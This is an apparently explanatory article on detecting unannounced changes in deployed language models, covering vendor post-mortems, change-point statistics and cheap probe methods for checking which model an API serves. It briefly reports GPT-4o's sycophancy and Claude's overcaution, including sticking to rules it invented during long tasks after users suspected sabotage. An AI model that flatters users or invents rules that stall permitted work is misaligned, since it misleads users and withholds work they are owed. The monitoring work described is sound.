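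Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. OpenAI launched the model anyway and later called that the wrong decision. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight such a feeling deserves.

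*Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, suggests that experts may notice subtle shifts better than benchmarks do, but expresses doubt that their judgments are stable or show how risky an update is. What people consider appropriate from a chatbot changes as they learn what it can do, so an expert panel's ratings can change even when the model has not.

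The length limit in Claude Code was a milder case of the same failure. Anthropic tested the new system prompt for several weeks and saw no decline. During the April investigation, it removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each, used a broader set of evaluations, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation. If that means three percentage points from a pass rate near 50%, detecting it would take about 4,350 independent trials per version by the formula above. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its test. It also tested several lines on several evaluations, so one drop may be chance, though the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely. Removing one sentence had little downside, so Anthropic had good reason to act before it was certain.

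OpenAI published more evidence when it changed ChatGPT's tone again on 29 October 2026. The update made GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version, briefer and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's own report showed that the new version did worse than the 7 October version on all six measures of factual error. The score on a mental-health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old score was equally uncertain and independent of the new one, the drop is 2.2 standard errors, just enough for significance at the 5% level. Infobae also cites the technology site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI's release note contained no comparative results on flattery. Readers of the note therefore could not check whether the model had become less flattering.

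### Why users noticed

A service with millions of users handles far more requests in a day than any evaluation, and the faults affected some users more than others. Misrouting affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, but about 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Because routing was sticky, some of them then got one bad answer after another. The later rows of the dilution table describe these users better than the earlier ones.

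Some symptoms are also so rare in a healthy system that a single example is strong evidence of a fault. Suppose a fault puts a Thai word into 0.8% of answers. After *m* requests, the chance of having seen at least one such word is 1 − 0.992ᵐ, which reaches 95% at 373 requests. In the earlier example, detecting a fault this common from the average success rate took 1.5 million trials per period. In the Codex investigation, Tibo's team traced a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions and confirmed that it explained reports of answers switching language mid-sentence.

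Users also do things that nobody has put in a test, such as returning to a session after a break or asking ChatGPT whether to act on a bad idea. In the GPT-4o case, users complained within hours, and by 26 April Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much", as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports. The emails from March were harder to recognize as a warning because their senders were delighted with ChatGPT, and a count of complaints would have left them out.

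### Telling these reports from ordinary complaints

Anthropic says in both of its post-mortems that it found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A large service receives complaints even when nothing has changed. If a million users each give an unchanged model ten tasks in a week, and it has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task, about 6,400 of them will see it fail at least six times by chance alone. Some will conclude that someone has made the model worse. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison found the August notice about Opus 4.1 notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Some of the complaints in early August 2025 may have come from chance failures, since misrouting then affected fewer than one request in a hundred.

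Anthropic's privacy rules made user complaints harder to assess. The rules limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so when someone posted that Claude had become worse, engineers often lacked the exchange that could have shown why. By 2026 some users were analysing their own session logs, which gave Anthropic more evidence than a general impression would.

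OpenAI reached its conclusion about GPT-4o after two days of monitoring, and neither of its two accounts describes the user reports as hard to tell from ordinary complaints. The closest parallel at OpenAI is the Codex investigation. Public complaints had grown since the launch of a new model in September 2025, but the team saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own use or in its main product metrics. To sort the reports, the team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a conversation to the machine that had served it, and was soon going through more than 100 issues a day. It found several small faults but no single large one. It also found that users' setups had become more complicated and that more sessions were long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, a step that lowers accuracy. Some of those users were right that their results had got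 worse, even if the model had stayed the same.

User complaints may prove little by themselves. In late 2026, several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, and some published logs in which it seemed to admit this. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна reports in *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* that Anthropic denied any intent and blamed mistakes and excessive caution, including a tendency to stick to rules the model had made up for itself during long tasks. Drew Breunig, who founded a software company, objected that asking the model about its motives proves nothing, because it almost always apologises after a failed session, even for correct decisions. Logs of what Claude did are better evidence than its apologies, but showing that its behaviour had changed would also require comparable logs from an earlier period.

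## Dating a change that nobody announced

Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest using standard change-point methods to find the dates on which a model's behaviour may have shifted. These methods need only a time-ordered series of scores, but they differ in their assumptions about the scores and in their output.

One invented series can illustrate all of them. A tester runs 350 trials a week for 12 weeks. The pass rate averages 58% over the first six weeks and 54% over the last six.

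### Trying every date

The simplest model allows exactly one change, after some week *k*, and assumes that the weekly scores differ from the two pass rates only by independent chance. For each possible *k*, the investigator takes the mean score before and the mean score after, and adds up the squared distances of the scores from their means:

S(k) = Σ (yₜ − mean before)² for weeks up to k + Σ (yₜ − mean after)² for later weeks

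The estimated change point is the *k* with the smallest S(k). Bai worked out the theory of this method in *Least squares estimation of a shift in linear processes* (1993).

| Week | Score | S(k) if the change came after this week | Before-after difference, in standard errors | Probability of this date (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.1% | 96.8 | 1.24 | 4% |
| 2 | 60.3% | 74.5 | 2.17 | 12% |
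| 3 | 56.0% | 83.1 | 1.87 | 6% |
| 4 | 54.9% | 92.8 | 1.45 | 3% |
| 5 | 56.6% | 91.5 | 1.51 | 3% |
| 6 | 61.1% | 59.6 | 2.61 | 27% |
| 7 | 55.7% | 60.5 | 2.59 | 25% |
| 8 | 53.1% | 78.2 | 2.04 | 8% |
| 9 | 51.1% | 100.5 | 1.01 | 2% |
| 10 | 56.9% | 93.4 | 1.42 | 4% |
| 11 | 55.4% | 87.6 | 1.69 | 6% |
| 12 | 51.7% | | | |

Week 6 fits best, but week 7 fits almost as well. The method would have returned a week even if the system had never changed, because some split always fits best. Determining whether the system changed at all requires a separate test.

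### The price of searching for the date

If the date came from outside the scores, for instance from a release note, the Chow test applies. It compares S, the squared error around a single mean for the whole series, with S(k):

F = (S − S(k)) / (S(k)/(n − 2))

Here *n* is the number of scores. The square root of F is the before-after difference measured in standard errors, with the noise estimated from the scores. For pass rates, the binomial formula gives the noise directly. Each side has 2,100 trials, so the standard error of the difference is 1.53 points, and a fall of 4 points is 2.61 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96. In an unchanged system, chance would produce a difference this large at a date fixed in advance about 0.9% of the time.

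An investigator who searched for the date has picked the largest of eleven differences, which is often large by chance. With a threshold of 1.96, roughly one in four 12-week series with no change would appear to show one. Andrews proposed a test for this case in 1993 that uses the largest squared difference over all candidate dates, and he corrected its thresholds in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003). Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of the series, where one of the two means would rest on too few scores. For a single mean and that range, the corrected 5% threshold is 8.68, or 2.95 before squaring, so the example's 2.61 falls short.

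Andrews found his thresholds by simulation. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated them directly and got 8.86, or 2.98 standard errors. The results differ partly because a simulation checks the series only at separate points and misses some of the peaks between them.

The threshold depends on how many dates the investigator allowed, as other rows of Andrews's table show.

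| Dates searched | 5% threshold, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 1.96 |
| Middle fifth of the series | 2.53 |
| Middle half | 2.81 |
| Middle 70% | 2.95 |
| Middle 90% | 3.12 |

If someone had a reason, before looking at the scores, to search only weeks 5 to 7, they could therefore accept the change that they would reject after a wider search.

These thresholds are for series much longer than 12 weeks, though. Leaving out the ends leaves only nine candidate dates, and a rough calculation with binomial noise then puts the threshold near 2.6, which makes the example a borderline case.

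A short series can also make a change look more significant than it is when the noise has to be estimated from the scores themselves. Hansen tested a model of US economic growth with seven coefficients and about 50 years of quarterly data. The large-sample table gave a p-value of 0.008, but a simulation built on the actual data gave 0.106. In the 12-week example, estimating the noise from the scores would raise the difference from 2.61 to 2.84 standard errors, only because these scores happen to vary a little less than the binomial formula predicts.

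### Cumulative sums

Another way to find the date is to keep a running sum of each score's deviation from the overall mean. The sum climbs while the system performs better and falls after the change. In the example, it peaks at 12 points after week 6, the same date that least squares gives, and returns to zero by week 12. In a long unchanged series, the peak exceeds 1.36σ√n only 5% of the time, where σ is the standard error of one score and n is the number of scores. Here σ is 2.65 points and the peak is 1.31σ√n, which is again just short of the threshold.

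Live monitors also use cumulative sums. The public tracker described in AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* tests 25 models on coding, reasoning and tool use. For each model and test, a Page-Hinkley detector subtracts the day's median score and a tolerance of 0.01 from the running mean, then adds the result to a total. For coding and reasoning, it raises an alarm when the total rises 0.30 above its lowest point.

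These constants suggest a scale from 0 to 1, on which a 4-point fall is 0.04. If the scores had no noise, such a fall after 100 stable days would set off the alarm on the 11th day. After ten stable days, the minimum history the tracker requires, it would never set off the alarm, because the running mean would sink towards the new level and the total would stop climbing at about 0.24. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence against a small change early in the record.

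The date of an alarm is also later than the date of the change. The date of the change can be estimated as the last day the cumulative sum was at its lowest point, since the climb began there. Estimates of the size of the change also need care. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) tested an older method for putting an interval around the new level after a cumulative-sum alarm. Intervals that should have contained the true value 85% of the time did so in 77% of simulated runs. The paper's own intervals contained it 99% of the time but were about three times as long.

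### A probability for every date

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for each date instead of a single best date. It needs two further assumptions, which for the last column of the first table were that every date was equally likely beforehand and that the size of the shift followed a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. Equal probabilities suit a system that is about as likely to change in one week as in another, but the chance of a change can vary over time.

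The two most probable dates, weeks 6 and 7, together have 52% of the probability. Reaching 95% takes ten of the eleven dates.

Those probabilities assume that a change occurred. To drop that assumption, the investigator compares how probable the scores are with and without a change. With the date fixed at week 6, the scores are 6.6 times as probable if the system changed as if it did not. With the date unknown, the investigator has to average over all eleven dates, most of which fit the scores badly, and the ratio drops to 2.2. Starting from even odds, the probability of a change is 87% with the date fixed and 69% with it unknown. Searching over dates therefore weakens the evidence here too, but through averaging rather than a higher threshold. The result also depends on the assumed size of the shift. Someone who had expected much larger shifts would find less support for a change of 4 points.

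### More than one change

A single-change model works poorly for a temporary fault. Suppose the pass rate were 58% for four weeks, 54% for the next four and 58% again for the last four, with no noise. The best single split would show a difference of only 1.2 standard errors, because the recovery cancels half of the fall. A model with two changes would show a difference of 2.5 standard errors.

The econometricians Bai and Perron extended least squares to several changes. The investigator sets a minimum length for a regime and a maximum number of changes, and the method finds the set of dates with the smallest total squared error. In a year of weekly scores, three changes can fall on 20,825 different sets of dates, and the number grows fast with longer series and more changes. Hansen explains that Bai and Perron avoid trying every set by computing the error of each possible stretch once and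 then combining the stretches. For a series of n scores, this takes about n² steps for any number of changes. Each added change reduces the error, so the investigator also needs a rule for when to stop, such as testing whether another change improves the fit by more than chance would.

PELT, which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley published in 2012, puts the stopping rule into the sum. Each stretch has a cost C, such as its squared error divided by the noise variance, and each change adds a fixed penalty β. The lowest total up to week *t* is

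F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + C(scores s + 1 to t) + β]

where *s* is the last change before *t*. PELT saves time by dropping any *s* that can no longer be the best last change, whatever scores come later. It returns the exact minimum and can handle very long records, but it assumes independent scores around flat levels and gives no uncertainty for the dates.

Whether PELT reports a change depends on the penalty, β. In the example, a change after week 6 lowers the cost by 6.8. A common choice of β is 2 log n, which is 5.0 for 12 scores, so PELT would report the change. With β = 8.68, Andrews's threshold, it would report none. The lower penalty is equivalent to a threshold of 2.23 standard errors, which by a rough calculation would raise a false alarm in about one in six 12-week series with no change. A published list of change points therefore means little without the penalty used to produce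 it.

### Well established but poorly dated

Bai (1997), in *Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models*, derived how far the least-squares date tends to lie from the true one. For a shift of size Δ in independent scores, the interval is

estimated date ± c × σ²/Δ²

and Hansen gives c as 4.7 for 80% confidence, 7.7 for 90% and 11.0 for 95%. In the example σ²/Δ² is 2.65²/4², or 0.44 weeks. The 95% interval is 4.8 weeks either side of week 6, which covers nearly the whole record. Even the 80% interval is 2.1 weeks either side.

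The length of the record does not appear in this formula. If the tester had a full year of scores on each side of the change, the fall would be 7.7 standard errors, too large to reasonably put down to chance in independent scores, but the interval for its date would still be 4.8 weeks either side. Scores from long before or after the change fix the two levels very precisely but do not show when the change happened. Moving the date by a week reassigns only that week's score, and a single score with a standard error of 2.65 points is weak evidence of whether the true rate was 58% or 54%.

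Only a larger shift or more trials close to the change would narrow the interval. For a 4-point fall, the 95% interval is about 1,700 trials on either side, or 34 days at Marginlab's 50 runs a day. For a 20-point fall, it would be about 70 trials on either side, or less than two days. When Anthropic's engineers investigated the complaints of August 2025, the candidate deployments were within five days of one another, so no affordable outside test could have identified the right one from a 4-point fall.

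Bai's interval may even be too narrow. He derived it for long series, and according to Hansen, Elliott and Müller argue that such intervals miss the true date too often when the shift is small or moderate. Their alternative keeps every date for which the scores on each side show no sign of a further change. At the 95% level, it keeps ten of the eleven possible dates in the 12-week series. It can also give odd results. Hansen's best estimate for the date of a break in US growth was the end of 1980. Bai's 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982, but the Elliott-Müller interval ran from mid-1981 to mid-2011 and excluded that estimate. Hansen recommends calculating both.

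*Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests* (2026) describes a newer method that estimates a date from half of the observations, then uses random reshuffling to shrink an interval around it. In simulations with 500 observations, its 90% intervals contained the true date at least 90% of the time on average, and weaker changes gave wider intervals. Methods that resample the data can be less reliable. In *Note on a non-parametric method for change-point detection* (2025), two kinds of bootstrap interval contained the true date less than 95% of the time when the shift was small and came early in the series.

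### Trends and memory that look like steps

All the calculations so far assume that the scores vary independently around a constant level before and after any change. A step model will return a date even if the system is declining slowly. A straight line through the 12 scores falls by 0.54 points a week and leaves a squared error of 66.3, compared with 59.6 for the best step and 107.6 for no change. The step fits slightly better, but its date was also chosen to fit the scores. These scores are not enough to tell whether someone switched the system to a worse version in week 6 or whether a staged rollout or a series of small releases made it gradually worse over three months.

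In longer records, a gradual trend can be mistaken for a series of abrupt steps. For an assumed decline of half a point a week over a year, again with 350 trials a week, PELT with a penalty of 2 log n would find about five flat stretches, and so report about four changes on dates when nothing in particular happened. Fitting a straight line as a rival explanation is an easy precaution. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for ozone researchers, recommends looking for changes of trend only in long records, and for no more than about one per decade.

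Autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring scores to resemble each other, has a similar effect. If low weeks tend to follow low weeks, an unchanged system will produce runs of bad scores that look like a change. Suppose half of each week's deviation carries over to the next and the spread of the weekly scores stays the same. The standard error of the before-after difference then rises by about 42%, and the example's 2.61 falls to 1.84, which fails even with the date fixed in advance. Twelve scores are too few to rule out this much autocorrelation, because an estimate of the carry-over would have a standard error of nearly 0.3.

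Climate statisticians have long struggled with this problem, because weather stations move and change their instruments. *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010) notes that positive autocorrelation is easy to mistake for shifts in the mean, and *Short Communication* (2020) suggests that some published change points in London house prices may be this kind of mistake. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) gives two main remedies. One puts the autocorrelation into the change-point model. The other predicts each score from the earlier ones and looks for changes in the prediction errors, which are uncorrelated if the predictions are good. Both require care, because a real step also makes neighbouring scores alike, and an analyst who overlooks the step will overestimate the autocorrelation. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), a study of the long temperature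 record for central England, notes that slightly different assumptions can give different change points. A date that appears under only one set of assumptions therefore deserves little trust.

It is unclear how autocorrelated language model scores are. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, put the same physics problem to one fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no drift, but they report that daily and weekly rhythms account for about 20% of the variance of the ten-answer averages. Their figures leave room for doubt, because random variation between answers could explain nearly all of that variance. The six rhythms they identified have a combined strength of 0.0014, which at 20% implies a total variance of about 0.0069. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages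 of ten independent answers from an unchanging model would have a variance of 0.0068. Running a test at the same hours every week protects against such rhythms, if they exist, at no extra cost.

*GardenBench* (2026), which tests many models daily, plots two weeks of scores from August 2026 and suggests that models may both improve and degrade after release. Some models' scores varied much more than others', but a model that answers less consistently will have more variable scores even if it hasn't changed. The daily movements are evidence of change only if they exceed the variation expected from the number of questions and the model's own inconsistency.

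### Choosing the metric after seeing the data

Investigators can search across metrics as well as dates. A dashboard may show accuracy, refusals, answer length and speed, each for several languages and types of task. If 20 such series are independent and nothing has changed, the chance that at least one shows a change significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An analyst who reports only that series, without correcting its p-value for the other 19, will usually be reporting noise.

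The choice of window works the same way. A 52-week record contains 1,128 windows of six weeks or more, though they overlap heavily and so give fewer than 1,128 separate chances of a false alarm. If someone picks a start date because the scores were high then, the later scores will look like a decline. One forum user suspected Marginlab of picking its start date this way.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. It works whether or not the tests are independent.

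| What the investigator searched | 5% threshold, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| One metric, date fixed in advance | 1.96 |
| Five metrics, date fixed in advance | 2.58 |
| One metric, date searched | 2.95 |
| Five metrics, date searched | 3.49 |

The last two rows use Andrews's table and share its large-sample assumptions. If the date were fixed, the example's 2.61 would just exceed the threshold for choosing among five metrics, but not the threshold of 2.64 for six. On 8 November 2026, AI Stupid Level had 75 detectors running, one for each pair of model and test, and none had raised an alarm. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm over some period, at least one false alarm would be almost certain. Bonferroni's correction for 75 tests on fixed dates requires 3.4 standard errors. Testing the same series again every day as data accumulate creates further chances of a false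 alarm.

Bonferroni's correction is too strict when the metrics move together, as accuracy on two similar coding tests would. A better method in that case is reshuffling, in which the investigator puts the 12 weeks in random order, keeping each week's scores on all metrics together, and repeats the entire search over metrics, windows and dates. After a few thousand shuffles, the share whose best result beats the one from the real order is a p-value for the whole search. This works only if the weeks are independent and the investigator can list everything the search covered, including charts that someone glanced at and dismissed, and people rarely remember them all.

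Writing the plan down first avoids most of the correction. The plan should name the metric, the subgroup, the window, the range of dates, the tolerance and the direction of the suspected change. If the record already exists, this works only if nobody has looked at the relevant part. An investigator can hide the results for half the tasks, search the other half freely, and then test the best candidate on the hidden half at the ordinary threshold of 1.96. However, the final test then uses only half the data. In the example, if the tasks were independent, a real fall of 4 points would average only 1.85 standard errors in the hidden half, and the test would miss it more often than not.

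## Detecting a different served model with small probes

Confirming that a pass rate has dropped by a few points can take thousands of trials, and the date of the drop may still be uncertain by weeks. Checking whether the same system is still answering is easier, because the tester can send any prompt and compare any feature of the replies, including features that no user would care about. A probe is a short request that the tester repeats unchanged for this purpose.

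### One letter in, one token out

Some APIs return the logarithms of the most likely next tokens' probabilities along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues base their method, log-probability tracking, on these numbers. Fine-tuning or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, so it tends to shift these probabilities even on a prompt that has nothing to do with the change. The test has five steps:

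1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. The API returns log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
2. Collect ten such replies in each of the two periods.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply, since the true value can't be higher.
4. Calculate S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|, where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token *i*'s averages in the two periods and *m* is the number of tokens.
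5. Shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups of ten, recalculate S, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.40 to −1.20. Then S is (0.12 + 0.20)/2, or 0.16. The shuffles show whether ordinary fluctuation between identical requests could produce a value that large. This test doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, but it does depend on the two groups not differing in some other way, such as one being collected at a busier time of day.

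The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many API providers, Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 reachable endpoints (23%). Providers can also block the cheapest version of the test by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

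### Small changes made on purpose

To measure sensitivity, the same researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark that takes an open model and makes 58 altered versions of it. Some versions are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others have random noise added to their weights, or a fraction of the weights removed. They applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing, which compares whole answers, and with a set of 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark.

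They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that the test statistic is larger when the original model is compared with an altered one than when it is compared with itself. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

| Method | AUC on TinyChange (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |
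| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |

Log-probability tracking has a much clearer advantage in cost than in accuracy, since its accuracy intervals overlap considerably with those of the algebra questions. The accuracy gap is wider for the smallest changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions worked reliably only when one in sixteen was removed, and model equality testing only when half were. All three methods had poor results with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

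The annual costs assume hourly sampling at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. They are correct only if each prompt is sent once an hour, so collecting ten replies takes ten hours, which delays detection somewhat. Collecting ten replies every hour would cost ten times as much with each method. For log-probability tracking, that would raise the annual cost from $0.14 to about $1.40, which is still trivial.

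### Prompts on the edge between two answers

Most APIs return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method for such APIs. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token.

If two tokens have scores z₁ and z₂ and all other tokens have much lower scores, the probability of sampling the first token is 1/(1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T)), where T is the temperature. Suppose an update raises z₁ − z₂ by 0.01.

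| Temperature | First token's share if the scores were tied | First token's share if it led by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% (rounded) |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% (rounded) |

Detecting the change from 50% to 50.2% with 80% power would take over 600,000 replies in each period at a temperature of 1, but about 66 at a temperature of 0.01. On an ordinary prompt, lowering the temperature makes a change harder to detect, because the model picks the leading token every time both before and after the update.

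The paper proves a general version of this. For two tokens, one reply carries p(1 − p)(δ/T)² of information about a small change δ in the gap between their scores, where *p* is the first token's probability and T is the temperature. As T falls, the information grows without limit if the tokens are tied, because p(1 − p) stays at ¼, but otherwise it disappears, because p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially.

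Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, and the arithmetic varies slightly from request to request. This is also why an API can give different answers at a temperature of zero, where the software is supposed to always pick the top token. The theory doesn't fully cover this case. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports that many providers' endpoints behave differently at zero than their behaviour just above it would suggest, and he isn't sure why.

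To find border inputs, the tester sends many random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This turned up at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints after 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after a longer search that also paid for reasoning tokens. The tester then samples each border input 50 times for reference. In a later check, the tester takes three replies to each of five border inputs and compares the share of each token with the reference.

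The experiments averaged the differences in token shares between the two periods over the five prompts and applied a threshold to the average. The simplest rule, reporting a change whenever a token appears in one period and not in the other, would raise too many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies from an unchanged model will all agree a quarter of the time, so with five prompts this rule would raise a false alarm in about three checks out of four.

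On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for a complete check every hour. Model equality testing, run at temperature zero to improve its performance, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still reached 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. All of these tests used simulated traffic and models of at most 9 billion parameters, so sensitivity on frontier models is less certain.

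Border inputs found for one model carry over to some extent to other providers of the same model, but hardly at all to different models, so the tester may have to search for new ones after a real change.

### Comparing whole answers

Model equality testing, by Gao and colleagues, compares tokens beyond the first. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts in each period and counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If answers from the same period match each other better than answers from different periods, the distribution has changed. The reported median power of 77.4% is consistent with the poor results on TinyChange because Gao and colleagues tested larger alterations, such as compression to 4 or 8 bits and watermarking. Their test had much less power against a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.

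A related method, the rank-based uniformity test, needs only one answer per prompt from the API. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test compares that answer with about 100 from a copy of the model that the tester runs, and it needs the copy's token probabilities. An outsider therefore can't use it to test a closed model.

The audit by Richter and colleagues compares scores for a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity, and ignores shifts smaller than the tolerance ε. It works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a notional stake of 1, and after each prompt multiplies it by

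(1 + φ(b₀) − φ(b₁)) / exp(ε)

where b₀ and b₁ are the scores of the earlier and later systems' answers. The function φ is a small neural network trained on previous results to find differences between the two. If the shift is within the tolerance, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check after every answer and stop as soon as it does, without the build-up of false alarms that comes from repeating an ordinary test every week. With up to 2,000 prompts, the audit detected even the mildest of ten deliberately corrupted versions of Llama-3 almost 80% of the time. It needs a reliable scoring function, however, and for behaviours such as deception nobody has a good one.

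An endpoint fingerprint is a collection of replies to a fixed set of prompts. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 requests for a few tokens each, turn the replies into vectors with an embedding model, and compare the vectors from two fingerprints. Because the prompts are the same for every model, the tester doesn't have to find new ones after a change. In controlled tests, they detected a new model version, 8-bit compression and a switch of serving software with the first fingerprint after the change, but needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

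In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, because models differ in which answers they give most often. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with a stored reference. In a test of 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the method distinguished nearly every pair, even among models from the same company.

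| Method | What the tester needs | Size or cost | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from the API | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | The first token's probabilities have moved |
| B3IT | Text, and a very low temperature | $2.20 a year for an hourly check | Nearly tied tokens now appear in different proportions |
| Model equality testing | Text | $146 a year for one answer per prompt an hour | The wording of answers has a different distribution |
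| Behavioural shift audit | Text and a scoring function | Hundreds to thousands of prompts | The chosen behaviour has moved beyond the tolerance |
| Fixed-prompt fingerprint | Text and an embedding model | 800 short requests | Short replies have a different distribution |
| Finite-choice fingerprint | Text and a trusted reference | 250 requests, $0.003 to $0.048 | The model's preferences differ from the reference |

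Only the behavioural audit involves a judgment about which differences matter. The other methods test for any difference, and their p-values indicate how strong the evidence for a difference is, not how important the difference is.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that *LLMmap*, which identifies models, distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. But a tool for identifying a model should ignore small updates to it, which a change detector has to find. The same paper cites Cai and colleagues, who concluded that tests of output alone do not reliably detect subtle substitutions.

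### What monitoring of real endpoints found

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities hourly on 189 endpoints at 10 providers for more than four months. They didn't follow every endpoint throughout, and the combined tracking time was 42.8 years, an average of about 12 weeks per endpoint. They counted 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, on 29 endpoints belonging to seven providers.

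They had no list of true changes to check against, so they set a strict rule. Every hour they compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24, and they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The rule would probably have missed many of the small alterations that the same method detects on TinyChange, so the true number of changes may be much higher than 37. But two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, so they may not be separate events.

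| Provider | Endpoints | Combined tracking time (years) | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Deepseek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models. Whoever hosts such a model chooses the hardware, software and precision, so it may be less stable than users expect of a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's endpoints had no suspected changes, which is encouraging, but the record is short. If changes occur independently, this record is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 per endpoint per year.

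In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some providers about the changes they had found by then. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and none of them confirmed a particular change.

B3IT's field trial was smaller, checking 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. It counted a change only if the difference from the reference stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four. It found eight changes. One matched a public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two others may reflect a similar replacement of an older DeepSeek model.

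### Harmless alarms and missed faults

In December 2025 Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The fingerprint gave no indication that users got worse answers. One of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study looks even more trivial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. This was probably a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens.

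A model can also fail an audit when only its instructions or sampling settings have changed. In tests by Miao and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits under moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive and passed at least 69% of audits under every minor change they tried.

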